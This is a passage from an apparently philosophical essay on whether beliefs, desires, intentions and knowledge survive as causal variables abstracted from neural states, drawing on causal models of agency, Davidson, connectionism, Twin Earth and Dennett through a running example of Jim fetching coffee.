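When the pot is full, these equations have two solutions. Jim either goes and gets coffee or stays and gets none, and the model doesn't determine which. Equations for a heater can have no solution. Suppose the heater is on exactly when the room is cold, and the room is warm exactly when the heater is on. Then if the heater is on, it is off, and if it is off, it is on.

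The usual answer is that Jim's walk doesn't depend on the coffee he will get. It depends on his expectation, which he has before he leaves his chair. Let E be 1 if he expects that going would get him coffee, S be 1 if he has seen a full pot, and D be 1 if he wants coffee. Then

E = S, A = E AND D, C = A AND P.

We can work these out from left to right, so the model is no longer circular. It also gives better predictions. Suppose someone empties the pot after Jim has looked at it. In the circular model, P = 0 forces C and A to be 0, so Jim stays in his chair even though he doesn't know the pot is empty. In the new model, he still expects coffee, walks to the kitchen and is disappointed.

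The same reply covers the mouse. Some arrows in its graph run backwards in time, from how getting the cheese depends on the mouse's position to the mouse's earlier choice. Kenton and colleagues connect this with Garrabrant's suggestion that agents are ways for the future to influence the past. But nothing travels backwards, because the cheese's usual location and the ice's usual slipperiness are standing facts that the mouse can learn from earlier trials. If we move the cheese in a single trial without warning, the mouse goes to the old place.

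Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, object to treating an intention as one more cause inside the system, partly because this creates loops like the heater's. Adding time steps removes the loops but requires measurements from several times. They propose keeping two copies of the causal model instead. The first describes what would have happened if the agent had left the system alone. The second describes what did happen, and in it the agent sets one variable according to a value in the first copy.

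Let weather be 1 on a warm day and 0 on a cold one, and let

temperature = weather + heater.

The agent turns the heater on if the temperature would be below 0.5 with the heater off. On a cold day, the temperature in the first copy, where the heater is off, is 0, so the agent turns the heater on in the second copy and the temperature there is 1. Arrows run only from the first copy to the second, so the two copies cannot form a loop.

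We intervene on the agent's desire by replacing the rule, or the variable that the rule depends on. This also suggests how to discover what someone wants. Compagno and Zennaro simulate a person who smokes for pleasure and damages their lungs by doing so. The smoking continues as before when they remove the damage but changes when they remove the pleasure, so pleasure was the aim.

They also use the method to detect agents. Without an agent, their simulated heater goes on and off at random, regardless of the weather. In 10,000 simulated observations with an agent at work, the heater and the weather are clearly correlated. But a wire from an outdoor thermometer to the heater would also produce a correlation. Compagno and Zennaro accept that one could explain such data by adding an arrow to the causal model instead of an agent, so the method can detect agents only if we already trust the model.

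Taken literally, their simulated agent also behaves oddly on cold days when the heater would have come on by itself. The temperature in the first copy is already 1, so the rule sets the heater to off and the room stays cold. This doesn't happen if the heater stays off until someone turns it on.

A more basic problem is that the temperature in the first copy never occurs, so nothing in anyone's head can respond to it. At most, a person can respond to their present estimate of what the temperature would be. Compagno and Zennaro can leave this estimate out because they assume that the agent knows the true causal structure. They acknowledge that a mistaken agent might turn on the heater for no reason, but set such cases aside. To relate minds to brains, however, we most want to keep the estimate, because it is the variable that neurons could realise.

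### Goals and beliefs with no inner causes

The last candidate makes no claims about the inside of the system. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, imagine a theorist who knows the system's policy, which is how it would behave, possibly with some randomness, given any sequence of inputs. The theorist then invents an environment for the system. At each step the environment takes the system's action, returns something for it to sense, and records whether the system has succeeded, which the system may not be able to sense.

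If a system's policy maximizes its chance of succeeding at least once in an environment, a theorist may treat that environment as what the system believes and the success as what it wants. The believed environment need not resemble the real one. It might contain a kitchen full of coffee even if the real building has no kitchen.

Here there is no desire to intervene on. If the theorist replaces one combination of goal and environment with another, only the description changes. To change the system, someone has to change its policy, and then different combinations will fit. We made coffee worth nothing to Jim while holding his belief fixed, but the theorist can't easily do the same here because the goal comes as part of the environment.

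Beliefs and goals can become hard to tell apart when a system learns something. Suppose Jim orders a coffee with an app and only cares about getting at least one cup. There is a 90% chance that the order went through, in which case pressing button A would get him a second cup. If it failed, only button B will get him his first. The screen looks the same either way. Jim should press B, because his choice matters only if the order failed. An observer could explain this choice by saying that he thinks the order probably went through but doesn't care about a second cup, or by treating him as if he were certain that it had failed.

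McGregor and colleagues show that the second way of updating always works in their framework, unless the system has limits such as a poor memory. To update an attributed belief, the theorist conditions on what the system has sensed and done, and on its not having succeeded yet, even if it has succeeded. In Baker's equations, by contrast, desires don't affect how beliefs change. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the theorist can always switch to an equivalent environment in which only the first success counts, and ordinary Bayesian updating works there. Jim presses B in either case, so we can't tell from his behaviour which belief he has.

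They also prove that for every deterministic policy, some combination of goal and environment makes it the only optimal policy. The proof uses an environment in which the system can no longer succeed once it departs from that policy. They doubt that attributing a belief in such an environment would ever be a useful explanation, but their framework doesn't yet have a way to prefer better explanations. So if Jim's behaviour is predictable enough, we know in advance that some goal and belief will fit it perfectly, and we learn nothing about how he works from finding them.

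### A thermostat

For example, an old-fashioned thermostat has a metal strip that bends as it cools, and a dial that sets how far the strip must bend to close a switch and turn on the heater. The table shows how to interpret the thermostat under each approach, and what happens if someone rewires the heater to cool the room.

| Approach | Ordinary thermostat | After the heater starts to cool |
|---|---|---|
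| Baker and colleagues | Fits, with the strip as belief and the dial as desire | Fits only if it can never learn what the heater does |
| Ward and colleagues, using assigned utilities | Intends to warm the room | Still does, if we say that it believes the heater heats |
| Ward and colleagues, using behaviour | Has no intention to warm the room | Has none |
| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent, unless we include its designers | Does not adapt, which is why it is not an agent |
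| Compagno and Zennaro | Looks like an agent | Breaks the assumption that the agent knows the system |
| McGregor and colleagues | Acts as if it had any of many goals and beliefs | The same goals and beliefs fit |

On Baker's graph, it is easy to intervene on the thermostat's belief or desire. Warming the strip with a hand makes it "believe" that the room is warm, and turning the dial changes what it "wants". Eronen doubted that we have any clear idea of how to intervene on a thermostat's belief, but warming the strip seems a clear enough way. The belief is harder to specify if the heater starts to cool the room. A Bayesian agent would notice the room getting colder each time the heater ran, and would eventually stop believing that it heats. The thermostat never learns this, so if we say it wrongly believes that the heater still heats, we have to give it a belief that no evidence can shift.

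The two definitions of intention disagree because the thermostat is not a very good agent. If we assign it a utility for a warm room and a small cost for heating, then guaranteeing a warm room would make leaving the heater off just as good, so it counts as intending to warm the room. But suppose the building's central heating is certain to warm the room within ten minutes. A person who knew this would wait. The thermostat turns on the heater anyway, since the strip responds only to the present temperature. (It does leave the heater off in a room that is already warm, but that is the same policy applied to a different reading.)

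Kenton and colleagues argue that the thermostat and its designers together do adapt, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from rewards. Once training is over, the system usually can't adapt to a change in what its actions do, but retraining it would produce a different policy. On this view, such a system's beliefs and desires belong partly to the training process, so we might not find them in the finished network.

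In Compagno and Zennaro's account, a heater that is on when the weather is cold shows the same pattern that revealed their simulated agent. McGregor and colleagues consider even a thermostat worth studying as an "as-if" agent, and they stay neutral on whether it is a real one. Rewiring the heater doesn't change their analysis, because the thermostat's policy stays the same and they never consider its true surroundings.

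This disagreement is partly about the word "agent" and partly about which high-level model we should try to find in a physical system. If the model has only a belief about the present temperature, a desired temperature, and an action that depends on both, it is an exact constructive abstraction of the thermostat, with the strip and the dial as separate groups of low-level variables. If we add a belief about what the heater does, the abstraction fails, because no part of the thermostat differs depending on whether the heater heats or cools. A model with this kind of belief would probably still fit Jim. If Jane told him that the machine in the kitchen now dispensed only soup, he would stay at his desk, and something in his brain would have to be different for that to happen.

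## Which mental-state variables survive

A full model of Jim would need a variable for what he thinks the kitchen machine dispenses, and many more for his other beliefs, his desires, his plans and what he knows. Some of these may correspond to something in his brain while others don't, so we have to check them one kind at a time. A variable survives the mapping from neurons to minds if it meets three conditions:

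- *Uniform effects*: all the realisers of each value have the same effects on the rest of the high-level model.
- *Separability*: it is possible to set the variable without also resetting the others, apart from those it causes.
- *Coverage*: the states in the low-level model fix the variable's value.

The neuron that counted twice showed how uniform effects can fail, so we will assume for now that effects are uniform. The coffee model meets the other two conditions because we gave belief and desire their own neurons and made neither depend on anything outside the six neurons. There are good reasons to doubt that real beliefs meet these two conditions.

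### A belief among other beliefs

In *Mental Events* (1970), Davidson argued that nobody can assign beliefs to a person one at a time. For example, if a man answers "yes" when asked whether there is life on Mars, this shows that he believes there is only if he understands English, takes the sounds as a question and means to answer it. Anyone trying to define the belief by his answer, without using mental words, would have to add these conditions, but each one mentions another mental state, and Davidson thinks that more conditions would always be needed. According to his holism about the mind, a belief has its content only as one of many beliefs, desires and intentions.

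Davidson compares this with measuring length. We can assign lengths to planks only if "longer than" is transitive, meaning that if plank A is longer than B, and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. Measuring even one plank therefore relies on a theory about all of them. But a carpenter can shorten one plank without changing the others, so this kind of holism is compatible with separability.

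Davidson thinks beliefs depend on one another more deeply, because a belief's content comes from its place in a pattern of beliefs. If Jim lost enough of his beliefs about coffee, such as that it is a drink, that it comes from beans and that people keep it in pots, he would no longer have any beliefs about coffee at all. Let U be 1 if Jim understands what coffee is and 0 if he doesn't. Then U = 0 and B = 1 cannot occur together, so by Weslake's rule the two variables cannot share a model. We can easily fix this by leaving U out and saying that the coffee model applies only to people who understand what coffee is.

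Rationality adds further restrictions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism*, Kim read Davidson as holding that we would not credit someone with believing p and believing that p implies q without also crediting them with believing q. This rules out one of the eight combinations in which the three beliefs can be present or absent. If that combination were strictly impossible, no model with a separate variable for each belief could be a strong abstraction.

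But people often miss obvious consequences of what they believe, and Davidson allows for some irrationality. He rules out only confusion so widespread that it leaves nothing to be confused about. So his holism lets us change a belief or two while the rest stay mostly the same, but not a thousand beliefs at random.

It causes more trouble for the separate groups of neurons that constructive abstraction requires. Suppose we discover that Jim has always used the word "coffee" for tea, and thinks it comes from leaves. We should then say that the pattern (1, 0, 1) in his belief neurons realises the belief that there is tea in the kitchen. The evidence for this is in other parts of his brain, such as those that control how he uses the word. A map that assigns him this belief must therefore take those parts into account, as must the maps for his other beliefs about hot drinks, so the groups overlap.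 To keep them separate, we have to hold fixed whatever gives the beliefs their content.

### Is a state map a law?

Davidson also denied that any strict laws connect the mental with the physical. This seems to be a problem for the state map, which seems to consist of such laws. One of them is that whenever Jim's belief neurons are in the pattern (1, 0, 1), he believes that there is coffee.

Davidson's reason is that we judge mental and physical descriptions by different evidence. When we ascribe beliefs to someone, we try to interpret him as reasonably consistent and mostly right, and we have to be ready to revise the whole interpretation as he says and does new things. Nothing like this constrains a description of his neurons. Davidson accepts that beliefs supervene on physical states. He even accepts that some long physical description might happen to fit all and only the events that fit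 a given mental one. But he thinks that if we found such a match, we would have no reason to believe it was more than approximate.

If Jim's beliefs supervene on his brain, each complete brain state guarantees a particular set of beliefs, and each guarantee looks like the kind of strict psychophysical law that Davidson denied exists. Some of Davidson's defenders reply that such laws would be too detailed to be useful, since the same complete brain state is unlikely to occur twice. Others reply that nobody can currently state them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes both replies as unconvincing because the laws would still exist. Davidson himself suggested that the connections between brain states and beliefs hold only when other things are equal.

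A state map has to classify brain states that have never occurred but that a surgeon could produce, so a list of past matches would not be enough. Davidson would therefore reject an exact map from every possible brain state to Jim's beliefs. But he would not object to an approximate one, because he thinks we rely on rough generalisations about minds and bodies all the time.

We can also do a lot without any law about beliefs. We checked the coffee model against six neurons just by relating those neurons to Jim's movements. Davidson's argument applies only when we add that B is the belief that there is coffee, so it gives us more reason to doubt that label than to doubt the variable itself.

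Davidson's argument against strict laws is also weaker than it first seems. He conceded that all systems of measurement are holistic, so holism alone cannot rule out strict laws. Two equally good interpretations of Jim would not rule them out either, because there could be one set of laws for each. The argument has to rest on the role of rationality, and the encyclopedia reviews several attempts to complete it this way but finds none that works.

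### Sixteen sentences about animals

Everyday psychology seems to require more than separability. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, point out that we also expect beliefs and desires to act singly. In one example, Alice wants to send some email and talk to her research assistant, and she believes she can do both at her office. When she goes there, it makes sense to say that she went only because she wanted to talk to her assistant, even if wanting to send the email would have been enough on another day. We also think that Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator.

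Ramsey and colleagues use the term *propositional modularity* for the assumptions that beliefs and desires are distinct states, that they have content, and that each can play its own part in causing actions and further beliefs. They argue that some neural networks have no such states.

To show this, they trained a small network to judge 16 sentences, ten true and six false. It had 16 input units, which received an encoded sentence such as "Dogs have fur", four hidden units, and one output unit. Training adjusted the strengths of the connections, called weights, until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also judged some new sentences correctly, accepting "Cats have legs" and rejecting "Cats have scales". Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network on the same 16 sentences plus "Fish have eggs".

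If the networks stored each sentence separately, we would expect the second network to look like the first with something added. Instead, the two differed in many places. No weight or unit stored only the sentence that fish have eggs, and each weight helped store many sentences. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's belief that dogs have fur played a part in a particular answer. They add that the many possible networks that store this fact share no feature that we could describe in terms of weights and units.

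They conclude that if human memory works like these networks, there are no beliefs, just as there turned out to be no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off. They take no position on whether human memory works this way. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, Egan calls this the most widely debated argument from such networks to the view that beliefs do not exist.

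Comparing the two networks proves less than it seems to, because training normally starts from random weights. Two networks trained on exactly the same 16 sentences would usually differ in many places too. The claim that every weight helps with many sentences is more serious.

### Two beliefs in two weights

Suppose Jim's memory includes two weights, w1 and w2. When someone asks him whether there is coffee, he computes w1 + w2, and when someone asks about milk, he computes w1 − w2. He says yes if the result is positive and no if it is negative. If w1 = 3 and w2 = 1, the results are 4 and 2, so he says yes to both.

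Both weights contribute to both answers, and neither weight is the belief about coffee. But if we lower both by 4, the answer about coffee becomes −4 while the answer about milk is still 2, so Jim loses the belief about coffee and keeps the one about milk. As with the tilted circuit, we can separate the beliefs by translating the weights into other variables, here their sum and difference. Beliefs can therefore be separable even when each weight helps to store several of them.

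Ramsey and colleagues concede that discovering a hidden coding of this kind would seriously undermine their argument, but they think their critics have to show that one is likely to exist. At least one case is now known. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on the task that their logic circuit performs, which is to judge whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. Researchers could not find the circuit's two intermediate checks in any set of units, but found them after a rotation.

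This helps, but some problems remain. One is that two weights can hold at most two separable answers. If Jim's answer about sugar is just w1, it will always be halfway between his other two answers, so he can't believe in the coffee and the milk without believing in the sugar. The animal network had 73 adjustable numbers for its 16 sentences, which was probably enough. But people have an unlimited number of beliefs, such as that 1,001 is greater than 1,000, that 1,002 is greater than 1,000, and so on, and these can't all be separable. We wouldn't want them to be, since the network correctly answered that cats have legs without being taught it.

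Another problem is that the checks in the second network are patterns of activity, which exist only while the network is processing something. Ramsey and colleagues point out that you have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, although you may not have thought about it until today. A pattern of activity is too short-lived to be such a belief. A low-level model that covers standing beliefs therefore has to include the connections between neurons as well as their firing. Intervening on a standing belief requires changing connections, as researchers do when they edit single facts in language models.

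The remaining problem is whether beliefs act singly. Ramsey and colleagues imagine that Inspector Clouseau believes both that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service. Either would show that the butler lied about spending the night at the hotel and coming back by train. Let h be 1 if Clouseau uses the belief about the hotel, t be 1 if he uses the one about the train, and L be 1 if he concludes that the butler lied. Then

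L = h OR t.

Suppose he actually used only his belief about the train, so h = 0 and t = 1. If we delete that belief, he might think of the hotel instead, and L would still be 1. So we have to delete it while holding h at 0. If he then no longer reaches the conclusion, his belief about the train caused him to reach it.

This is a good experiment if something in Clouseau's brain realises h and t. Nothing in the animal network could realise them, because it classifies each sentence in a single pass and never infers one sentence from another. That seems to be a limitation of a very simple network, not of distributed storage in general. We would have to study a system that does draw inferences to find out whether its beliefs act one at a time.

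### What telling Jim changes

Psychologists usually have to change beliefs with words and pictures, whereas a surgeon who knew the right combination of neurons could perhaps change one belief and nothing else. Eronen used the misinformation experiments to argue that scientists already intervene on beliefs, but later became more pessimistic. *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions* (Eronen, 2020) argues that psychological interventions are usually "fat-handed", meaning they change several variables at once. They are also "soft", meaning they push a variable in some direction without completely determining its value. It is also hard to measure what they changed, and it is not known how much anyone can learn about causes from them.

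For example, Jane might tell some of her colleagues that people meeting in the kitchen have finished the coffee. This makes fewer of them believe that there is coffee, but it also makes more of them believe that the kitchen is busy. Suppose the share who believe there is coffee falls by 80 percentage points, the share who believe the kitchen is busy rises by 50, and the share who go to the kitchen falls by 66. We can't tell how much of the 66-point fall is due to the change in their belief about the coffee.

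A second message might help. Jane tells another group only that the coffee is finished. Belief in the coffee again falls by 80 points, but belief in a busy kitchen rises by only 10, and trips fall by 58. If b is the effect of losing the belief in coffee, c is the effect of thinking the kitchen is busy, and the two effects simply add up, then

0.8b + 0.5c = 0.66
0.8b + 0.1c = 0.58.

The solution is b = 0.7 and c = 0.2, so two imprecise interventions can replace a precise one if they are imprecise in different ways.

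However, the answer depends on measuring the changes in belief correctly. If the second message actually raised belief in a busy kitchen by 30 points instead of 10, b would be 0.575 and c would be 0.4, making the busy kitchen twice as important. Eronen also warns that we can't draw conclusions about individuals from findings about groups. An average effect of 0.7 might mean that everyone becomes less likely to go, or that 70% of people always respond to the news and 30% never do.

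These are serious problems for anyone trying to discover what a belief does, but separability requires only that the belief could be set on its own. Rescorla (2018), in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, argues that psychology explains behaviour by specifying how that behaviour would have differed if an intervention had altered someone's psychological states. Such a claim can be true even if nobody can carry out the intervention.

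Even an ideal intervention on a belief would be peculiar. Kaiserman (2018) reports in *Interventionism and mental surgery* that the philosopher John Campbell thinks interventionism needs amending before we apply it to psychology, because it requires interventions to be "surgical". A surgical intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes, which for a belief include the person's reasons. Jim might be staring at a full pot while an intervention held B at 0. If nothing he saw or heard changed B for a long time, Davidson could fairly ask whether we were still dealing with a belief. The intervention makes the most sense if it is brief and leaves the rest of Jim's thinking alone.

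### Water in the kettle

Separability concerns how Jim's beliefs relate to one another, while coverage concerns how they relate to the world outside his head. The classic difficulty for coverage comes from Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of ‘meaning’*. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is exactly like Earth except that the liquid people there call "water" is not H2O but a substance whose chemical formula he abbreviated to XYZ.

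Suppose Jim has a double on Twin Earth, whose neurons are in exactly the same state as his. (Human bodies contain a lot of water, so the two can't be perfect duplicates, but we could avoid this by choosing another substance.) Both think, "There is water in the kettle." Jim's thought is about H2O, and his double's is about XYZ. If someone secretly filled both kettles with XYZ, Jim's belief would be false and his double's would be true. The argument depends on the intuition that XYZ is not water, as teaching notes from the University of Washington stress, so it won't persuade someone who thinks that "water" covers both liquids.

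Putnam's conclusion was about the meanings of words, but similar examples have convinced many philosophers that beliefs have wide content. A state map is a function, so it must give the same output for the same input. The two brains are in the same state, but their beliefs are about different liquids. A map from brain states alone therefore cannot recover what a belief is about.

If we only study people on Earth, we may not notice that the label "believes there is water in the kettle" comes from our knowledge of Earth, not from Jim's neurons. The label is never wrong there, because the surroundings that matter never change. Geiger and colleagues similarly assume, for simplicity, that the inputs and outputs of a computation already have content, and they argue that a variable in the middle can get its content from its causal role. They deliberately set aside the question of how the inputs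 and outputs got their content, and Twin Earth shows that the answer may lie outside the system.

### Three repairs

One repair is to change what we count as the belief. Narrow content, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* (2002), is content that does not depend on a person's environment. Jim and his double might share the belief that the kettle contains some of the clear, drinkable stuff that comes from the tap. Intervening on this belief is straightforward because we only have to change neurons. But it is not the belief Jane would ascribe, and we can't tell whether it is true until we add the surroundings back. We also have to describe actions narrowly, so that both men reach for the kettle but neither counts as going to get water. Whether narrow content exists is controversial.

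We could instead enlarge the low-level model. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* discusses this move for beauty: if an object's beauty depends partly on its surroundings, we can say that it supervenes on the object together with the relevant surroundings. For Jim, let n be 1 if his brain is in the state that goes with thinking "there is water in the kettle", and let e be 1 if he has spent his life around H2O and 0 if he has spent it around XYZ. Let W be 1 if he believes that there is water in the kettle. Then

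W = n AND e.

The low-level model now fixes the value of W, so coverage holds, but uniform effects fails. Suppose Jim is thirsty and goes to the kettle whenever n is 1. If we set W to 0 by changing his brain, he stays where he is. If we set W to 0 by giving him a different history, he still goes to the kettle. Setting W to 0 is ambiguous in the same way as setting total cholesterol to medium.

A variable with three values (water, XYZ and neither) would solve this, since each value would have a definite effect on where Jim goes. But two of the values would have the same effect, so the difference between believing in water and believing in XYZ would not help predict his movements. Separability also fails, because e affects what both Jim's belief and his desire for water are about. The belief and desire variables therefore no longer have separate groups of low-level variables, and changing e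 changes both. And since e concerns Jim's whole life so far, an intervention on it would have to begin in his childhood.

The philosopher Fred Dretske offered a third repair, which gives content a different causal role. He distinguished triggering causes, which make something happen now, from structuring causes, which explain why a system is set up so that the trigger has that effect. Pressing a doorbell triggers the ring, and the electrician who connected the button to the bell is a structuring cause. In the same way, a state of Jim's brain triggers his walk to the kettle. That state is wired to his legs because, in the past, it occurred when water was present and acting on it got him a drink. The state's content therefore helps explain the wiring.

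Dretske's account of why content matters is attractive, but it places the intervention in the past. To change what content does, we would have to change what Jim learned, and once the wiring is in place, his history makes no further difference to whether he goes to the kettle this morning. An exact copy of Jim built today would go to the kettle too, although it had never learned anything. So Dretske's distinction shows how the content of a belief can be a cause of Jim's habits, but not how anyone could use that content to control what he does in the next five minutes.

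The best repair depends on what we want to predict. Narrow content is enough to predict Jim's movements, but we also need to know about his surroundings to predict whether his beliefs are true or whether he gets what he wants.

### Six candidates

The safest candidate is Jim's whole belief-desire state, treated as a single variable. Separability is not a problem because there are no other beliefs or desires to reset, and holism is not an objection because the whole pattern stays together. If we use narrow content, his brain fixes the variable's value. The whole state therefore survives, but it isn't very informative. With only 20 yes-or-no beliefs and desires, the variable would have 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible values, and the model would be a list of what Jim does in each case. We couldn't use it to predict what he would do if he changed his mind about the coffee without first picking out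 the part of the state that concerns the coffee.

A degree of belief on one question is a better candidate. Suppose Jim is 80% confident that the coffee pot is full. He also thinks that Sam, who usually makes the coffee, is 90% likely to be in if the pot is full and 30% likely if it is empty. His confidence that Sam is in should then be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. If we set his confidence in a full pot to 20% and keep the 90% and 30% estimates fixed, his confidence that Sam is in falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. We could instead hold it at 78%, but then at least one of those estimates would have to change. Either way, we can choose what else changes, and his opinions about football can stay as they are. Degrees of belief survive as variables if the questions are not too closely connected and we specify what the model holds fixed.

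A single yes-or-no belief, such as B in the coffee model, is less robust. If Jim believes that the pot is full whenever he is at least 70% confident, then 70% and 99% both count as B = 1. With coffee worth 10 to him and the walk worth −2, he goes to the kitchen in either case. Now suppose he is deciding whether to promise coffee to an important visitor, which is worth 10 if the pot is full and −50 if it is empty. The promise is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8 at 70% confidence and 9.4 at 99%, so he makes it only in the second case. Uniform effects fails here even if his neurons record his confidence perfectly. The yes-or-no belief survives only as a local approximation, for decisions with similar stakes and with his other beliefs held fixed.

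Basic desires probably survive, but a desire for something as a means is better treated as a summary of a basic desire and a belief. How much Jim likes coffee seems about as good a variable as his confidence that there is coffee in the pot, because we can imagine changing it while his beliefs stay the same. (It may also be wide, since his double's thirst is for XYZ.) But he can't want to go to the kitchen for coffee if he doesn't want coffee or is sure there is none there.

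We use the word "intention" in two senses, and only the second might survive. Ward and colleagues define intention so that what Jim intends by going to the kitchen depends on his beliefs, his desires and the policy he has chosen. We can't change what he intends while holding all of these fixed, so intention in this sense fails separability. In the second sense, an intention is a plan. Jim may decide at ten o'clock to go to the kitchen at eleven, then forget and stay at his desk, even though his beliefs about the coffee and his liking for it haven't changed. Such a plan could well have its own realisers in his brain, and it survives if a surgeon could add or remove it without changing his beliefs or desires.

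Knowledge fails most clearly as a variable for Jim's brain. He can't know that the pot is full unless it is full, so if someone empties it without his noticing, he stops knowing although none of his neurons has changed. We can restore coverage by adding the pot to the low-level model. The table shows what follows if Jim wants coffee. For simplicity, we count any true belief as knowledge in the table, although most philosophers think knowledge requires more.

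| Jim believes the pot is full | The pot is full | He knows it is full | He goes to the kitchen | He gets coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | No | No | No |
| No | No | No | No | No |

Jim can fail to know that there is coffee in the kitchen in three ways. In one of them, he falsely believes there is coffee and still goes to the kitchen. Knowledge therefore doesn't have a uniform effect on where he goes, so Jane should use his belief to predict that. But he ends up without coffee in all three cases. In a model of Jim and the kitchen, knowledge has a uniform effect on whether he gets coffee, while belief does not, because the pot may be empty when he arrives.

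## Rival mappings and mappings that come too cheaply

Two different descriptions of Jim's mind might both pass our check. We would then need some other way to choose between them, or a reason to think that neither is better. It would be worse if almost any description passed, because we would then learn nothing about Jim from finding one that did.

### Two interpretations of Ella

Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who have each worked out an interpretation of a woman called Ella. Their interpretations include beliefs and desires such as wanting to talk about football on Mondays or thinking she should get her queen out early at chess. Brown and Jones agree about most of these but not all, so they sometimes make different predictions.

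Suppose the two interpreters each make 100 yes-or-no predictions about Ella. They agree on 90, of which 85 are right and 5 are wrong. They disagree on the other 10, and each is right about 5 of those. Both are right 90% of the time. If there is no pattern in who is right when they disagree, neither can use his mistakes there to improve his interpretation. Each attributes his ten mistakes to noise, although they have only five mistakes in common.

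Some of the disagreements may matter a lot. In Dennett's example, Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if Brown is right, Dennett doesn't think this shows that Brown had found her real beliefs, because Jones can treat his failure as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order the steak or the lobster. Someone who examined Ella closely just beforehand would have found evidence for Brown's prediction. Dennett replies that examining her this way means giving up the intentional stance for the design or physical stance, and both men had accepted that details at those levels would sometimes make their predictions fail.

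He accepts that some interpretations are wrong. If we can save one only by supposing that Ella mistook some bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, we should drop it. But he thinks two good interpretations could remain equally good forever.

Interventions might decide between rival mappings, just as putting a coffee machine on Jim's desk would show that Jane or her colleague was wrong about him. If Brown thinks Ella orders lobster to impress her friends and Jones thinks she just likes it, we could seat her alone and see whether she still orders it.

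But the two interpretations could remain as evenly matched in experiments as in ordinary life, with Brown losing this bet and winning the next. We would then have two approximate abstractions with the same average error. Brown and Jones may also disagree about what counts as an intervention. If Brown asks a surgeon to remove Ella's desire to impress people, he means an operation on the neurons that his state map assigns to that desire. Under Jones's map, the same operation might be a change to two beliefs and a different desire. Each would check his model against his own description of what the surgeon did, and both models might pass.

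### Two exact readings of four states

This can happen even when both models are perfect. For example, a simple animal might have one hidden state with four possible values, which encode whether the animal has had a cue that food is nearby and whether it needs food. The animal goes to the food only if both are true.

We could read the state in terms of a belief and a desire:

B = cue, D = need, A = B AND D.

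Or we could use a variable V that records whether the cue and the need fail to match:

V = cue XOR need, W = need, A = (NOT V) AND W,

where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. We can call these the belief reading and the mismatch reading.

| Cue | Need | B | D | V | W | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
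| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both readings give the right action in every row. Each combination of B and D corresponds to exactly one row, and so does each combination of V and W. Both readings are therefore exact, because we can set the variables of either one however we like and it will correctly predict what the animal does.

Yet the two mappings differ on what depends on what. Suppose that the cue and the need are both 0. If we set D to 1 and leave B alone, the animal needs food but has no cue, so it stays where it is. If we set W to 1 and leave V alone, the animal goes, although D and W are both the animal's need. This happens because keeping V at 0 means keeping the cue and the need matched, so when the need changes to 1, the cue has to change too.

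No experiment on the hidden state could determine which reading is right, because the readings imply the same effect for every physical change to it. They differ only in which changes count as leaving everything else the same. The case of Brown and Jones is different because they made different bets.

If the hidden state has two separate units, one for the cue and one for the need, the definition of constructive abstraction does favour the belief reading, because B and D each have their own unit, whereas V depends on both units and W on one of them. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) uses the same recoding to show what a translation can destroy. Setting the cue unit to 0 is an ordinary intervention. In terms of V and W, it means copying the value of W into V, so V's new value depends on the system's current state. The translated model is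 still exact if we translate the interventions too, but it is no longer constructive.

Zaghw and colleagues also prove which re-descriptions preserve every constructive abstraction built on a given set of groups, where each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables. We can re-describe each group in any reversible way, and then rearrange the low-level variables as long as we keep track of which group they came from. Any re-description that does more than this destroys at least one such abstraction, though it may leave others intact.

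We can't simply ban the unsafe ones, because mixing units can be necessary to find a hidden belief, even though it also lets us construct rivals to that belief. The tilted circuit had mixed Jim's belief with the desire, so we needed a rotation that mixed two units to recover the belief.

The causes of the hidden state give us a good reason to prefer the belief reading, although they do not make the mismatch reading any less accurate. Suppose the cue comes from the smell of food and the need from an empty stomach. In the belief reading, the smell affects only B and the stomach affects only D. In the mismatch reading, the smell affects V, but the stomach affects both V and W. The belief reading is simpler, and we can easily change its variables separately by moving the food or feeding the animal.

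### Mistakes and ideal rationality

We may even prefer a description that is less accurate, as we seem to do when we say that someone has made a mistake.

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, objects that the intentional stance describes an ideally rational agent, which believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicts itself. People aren't like this. An astronaut can see an asteroid through the window and still forget to allow for its gravity when he sets the controls. A boy at a lemonade stand may give a customer two cents too little change. We easily explain such failures by saying that the astronaut forgot or that the boy isn't yet good at sums.

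These explanations also matter when we blame people. Stich imagines Oscar, a safety engineer who fails to stop an operation that causes an explosion. Oscar's data implied a danger, but nobody could have known this at the time, because showing it required a theorem that a mathematician proved six months later. An ideally rational Oscar would have seen the danger, so if we had to describe him as ideally rational, we couldn't give him the excuse he obviously deserves.

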